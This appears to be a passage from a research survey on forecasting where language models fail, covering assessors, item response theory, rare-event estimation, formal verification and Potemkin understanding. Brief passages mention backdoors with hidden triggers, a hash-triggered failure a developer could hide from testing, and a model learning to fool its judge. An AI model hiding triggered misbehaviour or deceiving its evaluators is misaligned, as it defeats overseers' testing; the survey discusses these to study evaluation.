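- **Components.** Their best adjustment to selected attention heads and other components fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions. Disturbing single components in valid cases could cause errors, but these were often meaningless strings, unlike the plausible "Search" boxes that the model normally invents.
- **Inputs.** The list of actions clearly influenced the choice, but they could not tell which of its properties led to an invention. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same element before and could recover it from its history even when they corrupted the list.
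- **Comparisons.** Tests of a mechanism usually need two prompts that differ in one respect. When they removed the valid action that the model had chosen, it invented one only 38% of the time, and the two runs then led to different pages.
- **Features.** The sparse autoencoder features that best separated invented from valid actions mostly had no recognisable connection to the behaviour.

The probe's direction also depended on the prompt's layout. When Aghzal and colleagues changed the list of actions from JSON to a numbered list, the probe became much less accurate and pushing along its direction had much less effect. So the direction can change the model's behaviour in one layout without explaining why the model invents page elements.

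The invented actions provide a better clue. The most common ones target elements such as "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which fit the model's plan but don't exist on the page. The agent should therefore fail unusually often when people would normally start the task by searching but the page has no search box. A forecaster could test this on new websites without knowing anything about the model's internals.

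## Predicting errors from behaviour alone

The forecast about web pages without a search box relied only on the agent's past behaviour. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that this approach can go very far. They say that accurate prediction in new situations is arguably impossible without understanding a model's internals, because some behaviour appears only in unforeseen circumstances, which no finite set of tests can cover. We can check this by training an assessor on a model's past successes and failures and testing it on tasks of a different kind.

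An assessor needs a description of each question that still applies when the subject changes. Learning that a model often fails on questions containing the word "molecule" won't help the assessor predict failures on a law exam.

### Rating questions by what they demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes each question with 19 numbers. Eighteen of them measure the question's demands. Eleven of these demands are general capabilities, such as logical reasoning and working out what other people believe. Five are fields of knowledge, and the last two are how unusual the task is and how long a competent person would need for it. The nineteenth number is the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

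Each demand runs from level 0 to level 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, one person in 10^(l−1) can solve a question at level l, which means one in 10 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 5. The researchers have not calibrated this rule against real test-takers. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

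GPT-4o rated the questions using written guidelines for each demand. On a sample of 900 ratings, it agreed well with the consensus of five of the researchers.

A model's ability on one of these scales is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. A 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. Typical questions in GSM8K, the set of math word problems, have demands of 2 and 1 respectively, and the model got 90.5% of them right. Problems in OlymMATH Hard, an olympiad set, have demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and it got 13.3% right. Problems with a quantitative demand of 5 are therefore a plausible failure region for this model, and they can be identified without running it.

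The researchers trained a random forest for each of 15 language models to predict the model's success on single questions. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts questions by thresholds such as "logical reasoning above 3". The researchers compared the forests with two assessors that work from the question's text. One was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, trained to predict success, and the other used word vectors, which are lists of numbers representing how words are used. The table gives the average AUROC over the 15 models, with more weight for the more accurate models.

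| Questions the assessor was tested on | Demand ratings | Trained Llama model | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| New tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

On familiar tasks, the ratings were no better than the trained Llama model at separating successes from failures, but their advantage grew as the questions became less familiar. Predictions based on the ratings were also better calibrated. On new benchmarks, they differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the Llama model. GPT-4o first had to rate every question, but training the random forest then took only four seconds on an ordinary processor, while the Llama model needed 300 hours on a graphics chip.

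The word-vector assessor did slightly worse than guessing on new benchmarks. This can happen when an assessor has learned little beyond the average success rate. Leaving an easy benchmark out of training lowers that average, so the assessor predicts too low a success rate on the easy questions. Leaving out a hard benchmark has the opposite effect.

The averages hide large differences between models. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks, but for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 it fell from 0.85 to 0.71. We can estimate how many false alarms would result from catching 80% of each model's errors on new benchmarks if we assume that the scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At its overall accuracy, GPT-4o makes 287 errors in 1,000 answers, and catching 230 of them would cause about 220 false alarms.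 o1 makes only 157 errors, but catching 126 of them would cause about 440 false alarms.

The researchers blame gaps in the training questions and too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and today's stronger models would fail on fewer of these questions, so an assessor would need harder ones to learn from.

Microsoft's article *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts how GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B will perform on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy. The article appears to confuse accuracy with AUROC, and familiar tasks with unfamiliar ones. The method's AUROC on familiar tasks was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B, and on unfamiliar tasks it was 0.85 and 0.84.

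Even so, the results count against the claim that prediction in new situations requires understanding the internals. The assessor did clearly better than guessing on benchmarks it had never seen, whereas probes, which read the internals, often transferred poorly to new kinds of question. But these benchmarks all consist of written questions with definite answers. Sharkey and colleagues are also concerned with behaviour such as backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. If no past test contained the trigger, an assessor would have no examples of its effect to learn from.

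### Difficult tasks and failed runs

Predicting whether an agent will complete a long task is harder in one respect, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A common starting point is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. In its simplest form,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

An agent with an ability of 2 has a 73% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 1. A task's difficulty is normally estimated from results on that task, so the method can't be used on a new one. *Agent psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and Girit, 2026) instead estimates difficulty from features that a language model extracts from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and the correct solution. A benchmark designer has all four for a new task, but a programmer with an unsolved bug doesn't have the solution. The paper also divides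 an agent's ability into a part for its language model and a part for its scaffold, the software through which the model acts.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) reports that a predictor using only fixed properties of the task reached an AUROC of 0.841 on unseen problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. This is within the range other researchers report for systems that monitor the agent as it works, so much of those systems' apparent success may come from recognising hard tasks.

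A forecast based on the task can help a user decide whether to try it at all or use a stronger model, but it can't show which attempts to stop. If an agent completes a task in five of ten attempts, for example, the forecast gives every attempt the same 50% chance of success. To learn to tell them apart, researchers need repeated attempts at the same task, and these are scarce. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) draws on a collection of 5,230 tasks and 497 agents, with an average of only 1.2 attempts per pair of agent and task.

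### Forecasting a score from a description

A forecaster may have to predict how well a model will do on a task before anyone has written the questions. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published test results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. They had a language model describe each test, leaving out its name and any results, and asked other models to forecast the score from the description.

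The best forecaster, GPT-5, missed the real score by an average of 14.8 points out of 100 for results published in 2025. Always guessing the average score would have given an average error of 23.0 points. GPT-5 might have seen some of the results in training, so Park and colleagues also had it forecast 79 results just after their publication. Its average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average.

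An error of 15 points is too large for deciding whether a model is good enough for a job. GPT-5 was more useful for comparing parts of the same test. It often predicted which part would score lower, especially when the real difference was large. This could help researchers decide where to look for a failure region.

Park and colleagues then examined the 100 accuracy forecasts with the largest errors and classified each by task type and by what went wrong in the forecast.

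| Classified by | Category | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | No clear score for random guessing | 35% |
| Type of task | Several reasoning steps that depend on each other | 27% |
| Type of task | Adversarial or specially filtered questions | 13% |
| Type of task | Other | 25% |
| Mistake in the forecast | Stayed too close to the score for guessing | 34% |
| Mistake in the forecast | Underestimated how errors build up over several steps | 32% |
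| Mistake in the forecast | Assumed that general ability carries over to every task | 22% |
| Mistake in the forecast | Other | 12% |

Errors build up quickly over dependent steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes ten steps only about 60% of the time, so a forecaster who considers only the accuracy of each step will greatly overestimate the model's score on the whole task.

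The most common mistake involves the number of answer options, a clue that is useful in moderation. When Park and colleagues changed only this number in 50 descriptions, from 2 to 20, the forecasts fell by 15.6 points on average. More options make guessing harder, but a capable model may rarely need to guess. Park and colleagues did not check how much the real scores would have changed. They also did not classify the successful forecasts, so the types of task in the table may be unusually hard to forecast or simply common.

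### Warning signs in the wording

Another method looks for trouble in how a model reads a particular sentence. Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, studied figurative language. "Break the ice" can refer to a conversation or a frozen lake, and a model that picks the wrong meaning may still answer fluently. They asked small models whether phrases were literal or figurative, and tried to predict the errors from the probabilities the models gave to the words of the sentence itself. The basic measure is surprisal:

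surprisal = −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

A token's surprisal is the negative base-2 logarithm of its probability, so a token with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits. Mi and colleagues combined surprisal with measures of how uncertain the model was about each next token and how much each token helped to predict the following one. They calculated these measures for the whole sentence and for the phrase in question, then trained a classifier on them. The method doesn't use activations or the model's answer, but it gives a warning rather than a prospective prediction.

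They scored the classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are wrong) and recall (the share of wrong answers that it flags):

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares their full set of measures with the best of three simpler signals, one of which is the average probability of the sentence's tokens. It shows F1 as a percentage for the smallest Llama model and the largest Qwen model they tested. All the results use the same type of classifier.

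| Test | Llama 1B, simple signal | Llama 1B, full set | Qwen 14B, simple signal | Qwen 14B, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms (DICE) | 85.3 | 81.9 | 0 | 27.6 |
| Metaphors (MOH-X) | 76.6 | 64.2 | 0 | 11.8 |
| Metaphors (TroFi) | 89.2 | 84.6 | 0 | 35.2 |
| Names that stand for something else (PUB 14) | 85.0 | 76.6 | 87.8 | 84.2 |
| Nouns that stand for something else (ConMeC) | 98.9 | 98.8 | 0 | 40.4 |

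The high scores for the Llama model are misleading. If a model is wrong 98% of the time, a classifier that flags every answer as wrong has an F1 of 99%. The simple signals probably flagged nearly every answer, since three different ones gave identical scores on most of the tests. Mi and colleagues write that their method helps small models most, but the table shows the reverse. The method did worse than the simple signals on the Llama model, but on the Qwen model it caught some errors in four tests where the simple signals caught none.

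An F1 of 12% to 40% is still low. The full set also requires someone to mark the phrase that might be misread. The makers of these tests had done this, but a user's own text has no such marks.

### What people expect

Most users have no assessor and rely on their own impression of what a model can do. When a colleague solves a hard physics problem, we reasonably expect them to manage simple arithmetic too, and people expect the same of language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected about 19,000 examples of how people generalise from one answer to another, across 79 tasks. These generalisations were consistent enough that a language-processing model could learn to predict them, but they often didn't match where the language models actually succeeded. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model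 such as GPT-4 could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen its good answers trusted it on questions where it was unreliable.

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) compared several families of models up to GPT-4. Questions that people found easy were also easier for the models, so human expectations helped predict errors to some extent. But the improved models had no range of easy questions where they made no errors, or where people could be relied on to spot the errors. They also avoided fewer questions than earlier models, and more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible.

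Both studies describe models that are now several generations old. The *Nature* paper on demand ratings partly updates them with results for GPT-4o, which got 95% to 99% right on four benchmarks with low demands throughout, but only 34% on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. So difficulty was a good guide to its average performance. A few of the errors on easy questions may be due to faults in the answer key or the automatic grading, but a user still couldn't assume that GPT-4o would answer an easy question correctly.

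Experts also find it hard to forecast average scores. Park and colleagues gave seven PhD students in machine learning and language processing the same kind of description that GPT-5 had received, for 20 tests each. The students' forecasts were off by 19.6 points on average, hardly better than the 21.7 points for guessing the average score. GPT-5 did better on the same tests. This is only a pilot, with seven people, and they were again forecasting the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

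### When a visible mechanism gets in the way

People might predict errors better if they could see how a model works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, with 3,800 participants across several experiments. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a simple model, which multiplied features such as floor area by fixed numbers and added up the results. Some participants saw these numbers, while others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight, but its predictions were the same in every version.

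People who could see the two-feature model's workings were better at predicting its output than people who saw only the price, but worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The model made these mistakes on unusual apartments, such as one with more bathrooms than bedrooms. It adds the same amount for every bathroom, so it overvalues a small apartment with three of them, which anyone could have worked out from the visible numbers.

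Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that information overload is the cause. Someone following the calculation has less attention left for the apartment and may not notice that it is odd. It is less likely that understanding the model made people trust it more, because participants who saw its workings did not follow its predictions more closely in general.

Predicting a model's output and predicting its errors are also different skills. People could predict the output just by repeating the model's calculation, but to predict an error they also needed their own estimate of the apartment's value, and the calculation could distract them from forming one.

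This is a problem for one proposed use of interpretability, a dashboard that would show users which internal features are influencing a chatbot's answer. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that it might help users spot errors. The apartment model had at most eight features, and seeing its workings still made errors harder to spot, whereas researchers have extracted millions of features from language models. A dashboard that stayed blank until it had a specific warning to show would demand less attention. Researchers could test both designs by giving people answers that contain known errors and counting how many they catch with and without each display.

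## How far prediction could go in principle

Probes, circuits and assessors all miss some errors. Better versions would miss fewer, but some limits would remain. The most basic one concerns testing.

Suppose a developer runs a model on n = 10,000 inputs, drawn at random from those its users send, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. This chance is 5% when

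(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p ≈ 3 / n

If a model passes all 10,000 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, more than 95% of such sets of tests would include at least one failure. A model that failed at the bound would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion tests without a failure.

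The bound also stops applying when the inputs change. Suppose the model always fails on one kind of request, which makes up one in 100,000 inputs at the time of testing. The 10,000 tests have a 90% chance of including no such request. If new users then raise the share of these requests to 1%, the model fails on at least 1% of inputs, about 33 times the bound. An attacker who discovers this kind of request can make the model fail every time.

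Testing every input is infeasible. The small language models that Wu and Hilton (2024) studied in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10^46 possible ten-token prompts. A computer that had tested a trillion prompts a second since the Big Bang would have covered less than one in 10^17 of them. The number of possible inputs matters to someone who wants to find every failure or show that there are none, but it doesn't affect the bound on the failure rate, which depends only on the number of random tests.

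### Proving that a network is right

Formal verification can cover more inputs than anyone could test, because one proof can apply to a whole set of them. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of this work on neural networks verifies local robustness, or resistance to small changes in one particular input. A proof that a network is robust to small changes in one photograph doesn't establish that it is robust to small changes in another.

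Checking a network can take a lot of computation because of the non-linear steps between layers. A common one, ReLU, passes positive numbers on and replaces negative numbers with 0. Once we fix which units pass their input on, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But each unit can be on or off, so 50 units have up to 2^50 combinations, or about 10^15, and large networks have far more than 50 units. Checking every combination is therefore slow, but other methods may be faster because many combinations never occur and a well-designed verifier can skip others.

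A method that needs less computation tracks only the range of values that each unit can take. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two units both hold the value x, and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but a verifier that uses only the two ranges has to allow for anything from −2 to 2. Over many layers, such overestimates can grow until the verifier can't rule out a wrong answer, even if the network never gives one.

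A proof also needs a written definition of "wrong". For an altered photograph, "the label changes" is enough. Nobody can write such a definition for a false biography, because whether it is false depends on the person's life, not on the text. For a similar case, Wu and Hilton suggest counting a program as buggy if GPT-4, when asked whether it contains bugs, ends its reply with "YES". This definition is precise, but a proof based on it would be about whether GPT-4 reports bugs, and GPT-4 can be mistaken. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did this work, points out in *Competing with sampling* that a model smarter than its judge could learn to fool the judge.

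### Shorter proofs from a known mechanism

Gross and colleagues asked whether knowing how a network works reduces the computation needed to prove that it performs well. They trained 151 small transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are only 64^4, or 16.8 million, possible sequences, so every one can be tested. The models got 99.92% right on average.

In all the models, a single attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the weight by about 3.4. The head then copies the numbers into the answer in proportion to their weights, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

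This structure lets a proof skip most of the sequences. For example, the model must be right on 4, 9, 30, 12 if it is right on the simpler sequences that keep the largest and last numbers and at most one of the others, such as 4, 4, 30, 12 and 9, 9, 30, 12. This follows because the head only mixes what it copies. A proof therefore only has to check sequences with up to three different numbers. Shorter proofs also use the fact that the last number in the sequence hardly affects how much attention each number receives. The table shows average results for some of the 102 types of proof that Gross and colleagues tried.

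| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of attention | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also replace two parts of the model with simpler approximations | 2 million | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the approximation errors | 4 million | 0.0003% |

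The proof in the second row needs about four million times less arithmetic than running every sequence, and it still guarantees 95.3%. The shorter proofs guarantee much less because the explanation behind them is incomplete. The parts of the model that this explanation leaves out have small effects, but a proof has to assume they do as much harm as possible.

Many small approximation errors that would mostly cancel out by chance can add up to a large effect in the worst case, as pixel changes do in an adversarial example. Gross and colleagues found this when they approximated three of the model's matrices separately. Each approximation was good, but the worst-case combination of the three errors was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, the problem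 will be worse in networks with many layers.

This strictness makes the method a good test of explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation by how tight a bound it gives and how short the proof is. A proof must hold even for the replacement signals that suit the circuit least, so it can't benefit from a favorable choice of signals the way a faithfulness score can.

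A guarantee of 70% accuracy doesn't locate the errors, and it allows over 300 times as many as the models make. The mechanism gives better clues. In an average model, copying is fully reliable only for numbers above about 6, so the model might fail when all four numbers are smaller than 7, but these sequences can account for at most 2,401 of the roughly 13,400 errors implied by the average accuracy. The model might also fail on a sequence like 40, 39, 39, 39, where the largest number gets 3.4 times as much attention as each of the others but only 53% of the total, which leaves little margin for noise.

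### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer who can't prove that a model never fails might still estimate how often it does. Wu and Hilton studied this for failures that ordinary testing would miss. They gave three small language models random text of defined kinds, such as pieces of Python code ending in a colon, and asked how often each model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. To find the true rates, they ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that ordinary sampling would almost always have estimated zero.

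One approach, importance sampling, makes the rare event more common and then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the normal probability of an input x and q(x) is its probability under the altered sampling, the failure rate is

P(failure) = E_q [ p(x) / q(x) · fail(x) ]

where fail(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and E_q is the average over inputs drawn from q. Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt starts with a certain token, which happens once in a million prompts. If the tester makes one prompt in ten start with it, 1,000 prompts will contain about 100 failures. Each counts as only 1/100,000 of a failure, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

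This approach requires the tester to find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton's other approach extrapolates from the activations of inputs that don't cause it. They recorded the activations just before the output, split each one into two uncorrelated parts, and combined every first part with every second part. This turns 1,000 real activations into a million artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token even if none of the real ones did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

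Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling would fail on a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, because nobody knows a feasible way to find an input with a particular hash. The chance that a random input produces that hash is still easy to estimate. If we treat the output as random, it is one in 2^256.

The comparison also favored importance sampling. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that the method often returns zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton's scoring rule couldn't handle zeros, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer wouldn't know in practice.

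Parulekar and Liu developed a method that estimates the probability of a failure in stages. An event with a probability of one in a billion can be split into nine steps that each have a probability of one in ten, given the step before, and each step is common enough to measure. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method did better than the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. When they penalised underestimates much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate, a bias that someone checking for catastrophic failures might prefer.

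### Estimates from the weights alone

These methods all run the model many times. ARC wants to replace the runs with reasoning about the model's structure. *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Its probability is one in 10^18, so random testing would need about 10^18 runs to find it. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the three estimates.

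The result depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If the second and third nearly always accompany the first, the true probability is close to one in a million, a trillion times higher than if the conditions were independent. This correlation may exist only in the inputs that users send, in which case studying the weights would not reveal it.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), also at ARC, estimated a network's average output without running it. They studied simple networks with random weights and random inputs. If the input to a ReLU unit follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, we can calculate without sampling that the unit's average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Their method calculates each layer's averages and correlations from those of the layer before, along with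 corrections for departures from a bell curve.

For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling while using less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events. Using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network, it estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. Sampling that many runs would usually find no such events.

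The networks in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* were untrained. ARC explains in the paper that training can make complicated relations between units important, while the method tracks only the simplest ones. The method may need extra information, collected during training, about which relations to follow.

Trained networks are hard to analyse even when they are tiny, but understanding the mechanism of one such network let ARC predict both where it fails and how often. The network has 10 weights and picks the smaller of two numbers. It comes from ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC worked out from the weights that the network goes wrong only when the two numbers are within about 0.05% of each other, which should happen about once in 13,000 pairs. The measured error rate was very close to this.

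The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, while language models have billions. A network with 432 weights finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. ARC has explained several of that network's units but can't yet estimate its accuracy from the weights as efficiently as by running it.

ARC is looking for explanations that an algorithm would turn into estimates. The explanations could be as long as the network itself, and ARC doesn't expect people to understand them. It plans to train models until their estimated rate of catastrophic behaviour is acceptably low. An estimated rate doesn't show where a model fails, but a forecaster could find a failure region by comparing the estimates for different sets of inputs.

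Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, argues in *Returning to ARC* that without knowing why a network works, we can't tell which changes to its inputs will make it stop working. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI broadly surpasses people and makes the researchers' work obsolete.

### When running the system is the fastest way to find out

There is also a general argument that such shortcuts may not exist. For some systems that follow simple rules, the fastest known way to find out what they will do is to run them step by step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called this computational irreducibility. The standard examples are cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to their neighbours' colours. In some of them, changing one cell at the start can change much of the later pattern. If large networks are like this,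 studying their weights can't replace running them. Their behaviour also depends on their surroundings, so laboratory tests can't fully replace observing them in use.

Predicting a language model's exact answer to a single question probably takes not much less computation than running the model. This limit matters little, because running the model on one question takes little compute. It is harder to know the right answer, which the forecaster needs in order to tell whether the model's answer is an error. For an agent that acts on live websites, running the model isn't enough, because the forecaster would also have to simulate the websites and the people who use them.

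The argument is weaker against coarse predictions, which leave out most of the detail. Nobody knows how to find the SHA-256 hash of a text without computing it, but about half of all hashes begin with a 0 bit. A weak player can't foresee a strong chess program's moves, but can be confident that the program will win. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues make the conjecture, which they call bold, that reasoning from the rules and the networks' strategies could be enough to estimate how often one chess network beats another, without having them play.

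Irreducibility is also a matter of degree, and the comparison with cellular automata doesn't show how irreducible a trained network is. Christiano notes that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained nearly every surprising pattern in the computations they study, and believes that neural networks differ only in being more complex. That would make explanations possible, but finding them could still be impractical. Christiano thinks it more likely than not that explaining a network's behaviour is much harder than training the network to produce it.

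### Are failure regions coarse enough?

Predicting a failure region is coarse, because it means predicting that a model will often fail on a group of inputs without identifying which ones. Forecasters can already describe some of these regions without following the model's computation. For example, a base model will often get the birthdays of rarely mentioned people wrong, and a model that can solve quantitative problems up to difficulty level 4.5 will often fail at level 5.

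In both cases, many inputs share one cause of failure, so their other details hardly matter. If the training data don't contain a birthday, rewording the question won't supply it. A chess program's wins are predictable for a similar reason. The program can adapt to whatever its opponent does, so many different games end in the same result.

Other errors depend on details of the input. Two characters made Claude miscount the length of a line, and changing "bone" to "snack" could correct GPT-2's choice between two names. A forecaster who knows only that Claude usually breaks lines correctly, or that GPT-2 usually picks the right name, has no reason to expect these errors. They are much harder to foresee than the models' successes, just as a strong chess program's rare losses are much harder to foresee than its wins.

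A short description can predict a network's errors only if they have something in common. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^1,431 possible descriptions of 1,000 characters, but there are more than 10^47,000 ways to choose 13,400 errors from the 16.8 million sequences of four numbers. Almost none of these sets has a description that short. This doesn't rule out prediction, because the errors left after training aren't a random set and a failure region doesn't have to match them exactly. But some of a network's errors could fit a pattern while others don't.

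Someone who hides a failure on purpose can make it even harder to find. Suppose a developer builds a model that misbehaves only when the prompt's SHA-256 hash equals a stored value. The developer, who knows a matching prompt, could trigger the failure at any time, but random tests would practically never trigger it. A forecaster who found the check in the weights could state the exact condition for failure, but would have no feasible way to find a prompt that meets it.

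## What unpredictable errors show about understanding

When a network makes an error that nobody foresaw, people tend to conclude that either the network's understanding of its subject or our understanding of the network is shallow. The two conclusions are independent. An engineer can understand a pocket calculator completely, although the calculator understands nothing. And a student may believe that a teacher understands chemistry deeply without being able to predict the teacher's next mistake.

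In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) explain why errors make us doubt someone's understanding. We often have to decide whether to trust a doctor or a pilot before we have seen much of their work, so we look for signs that they grasp how the parts of their subject are connected. People who do are more likely to cope with unfamiliar cases. If someone does well in routine cases but fails erratically in others, we take this as evidence that they don't understand the subject. Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer applied the same reasoning to AI systems in 2023.

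### Potemkin understanding

A teacher can test whether a person understands a concept with a few questions because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question can expose the mistake. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that we learn much less from such tests about a language model, because it may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would.

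They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function f, which assigns 1 to the examples x that it counts as valid and 0 to the others. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set S of examples that satisfies this condition:

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who gets the keystone right has therefore understood the concept, but a model whose interpretation lies outside F_h can get it right and still be wrong about other examples. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the villages said to have been only façades. A model's good exam result still suggests that it will do well on similar exams, but doesn't show that it can use the concepts the exam covers.

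In the paper's main example, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when it had to write in that scheme, it used words that don't rhyme. Asked whether those words rhyme, it answered correctly that they don't.

Mancoridis and colleagues tested how common this is by asking seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then counted how often a model misused a concept it had defined correctly. They also ran two automatic tests on nine models, in which each model graded its own work. For tests with two possible answers, they doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The last column of the table shows the error rates without this doubling.

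| What the model had to do | Published rate | Actual share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it fits, or no longer fits | 0.40 | 40% |
| Recognise whether its own example fits | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

In one case from the last row, Claude had to say how two people are related if a grandfather of one person's father and a grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It correctly wrote that they are third cousins, then rejected its own answer.

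The argument's weakest premise is that people who understand a concept would not make these errors. Mancoridis and colleagues based this on their own judgment of example errors and did not give the tasks to people. Their judgment is convincing for the rhymes but less so for psychology, where the models had to say whether online forum posts showed a particular bias and experts supplied the right answers. Someone who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well disagree with an expert about a real post, and students can often recite a definition before they can apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues partly dealt with this by also requiring several correct classifications before they counted a concept as passed. Models that met this stricter condition did only modestly better on further examples.

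The formal definition is also stricter than our ordinary idea of understanding. It requires f to equal f* exactly, so one wrong example, even a slip, shows that a model doesn't understand. It also assumes that the model has a single interpretation of each concept. The fourth row suggests that this is often false, since the same model may produce an example of a concept and then deny that it is one.

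The experiment does show that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use the concept. This matters for forecasting however we define "understanding", because people naturally expect someone who can explain a concept to be able to use it.

### Arithmetic from many rough rules

Another way to judge how well a model understands something is to find out how it gets its right answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four language models to see how they solve arithmetic problems such as 226 − 68 when they can't write out the steps.

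Llama 3 8B, the main model in the study, does arithmetic using neurons in its later layers that each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. Many of these neurons slightly raise the scores of the answers that fit. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. The model used neither the method children learn at school nor a memorised table of answers.

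Many rough rules can together produce an exact answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, a second favours results that end in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The numbers 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, but only 158, the right answer, also fits the third.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into patterns of this kind. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on sums that fit the pattern, and generally fell less on other sums. They call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and contrast it with a true algorithm, which would work for any numbers.

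Queloz and Beckmann's account suggests that this reflects a partial understanding. They treat understanding as a matter of degree, which is deeper when a person's or system's internal model of a subject is more compact, accurate and widely applicable. Thousands of rough rules take much longer to state than column subtraction and cover fewer cases, so they amount to a shallower understanding of arithmetic. But each rule captures something true about numbers, and people use similar rules to check a sum in their heads.

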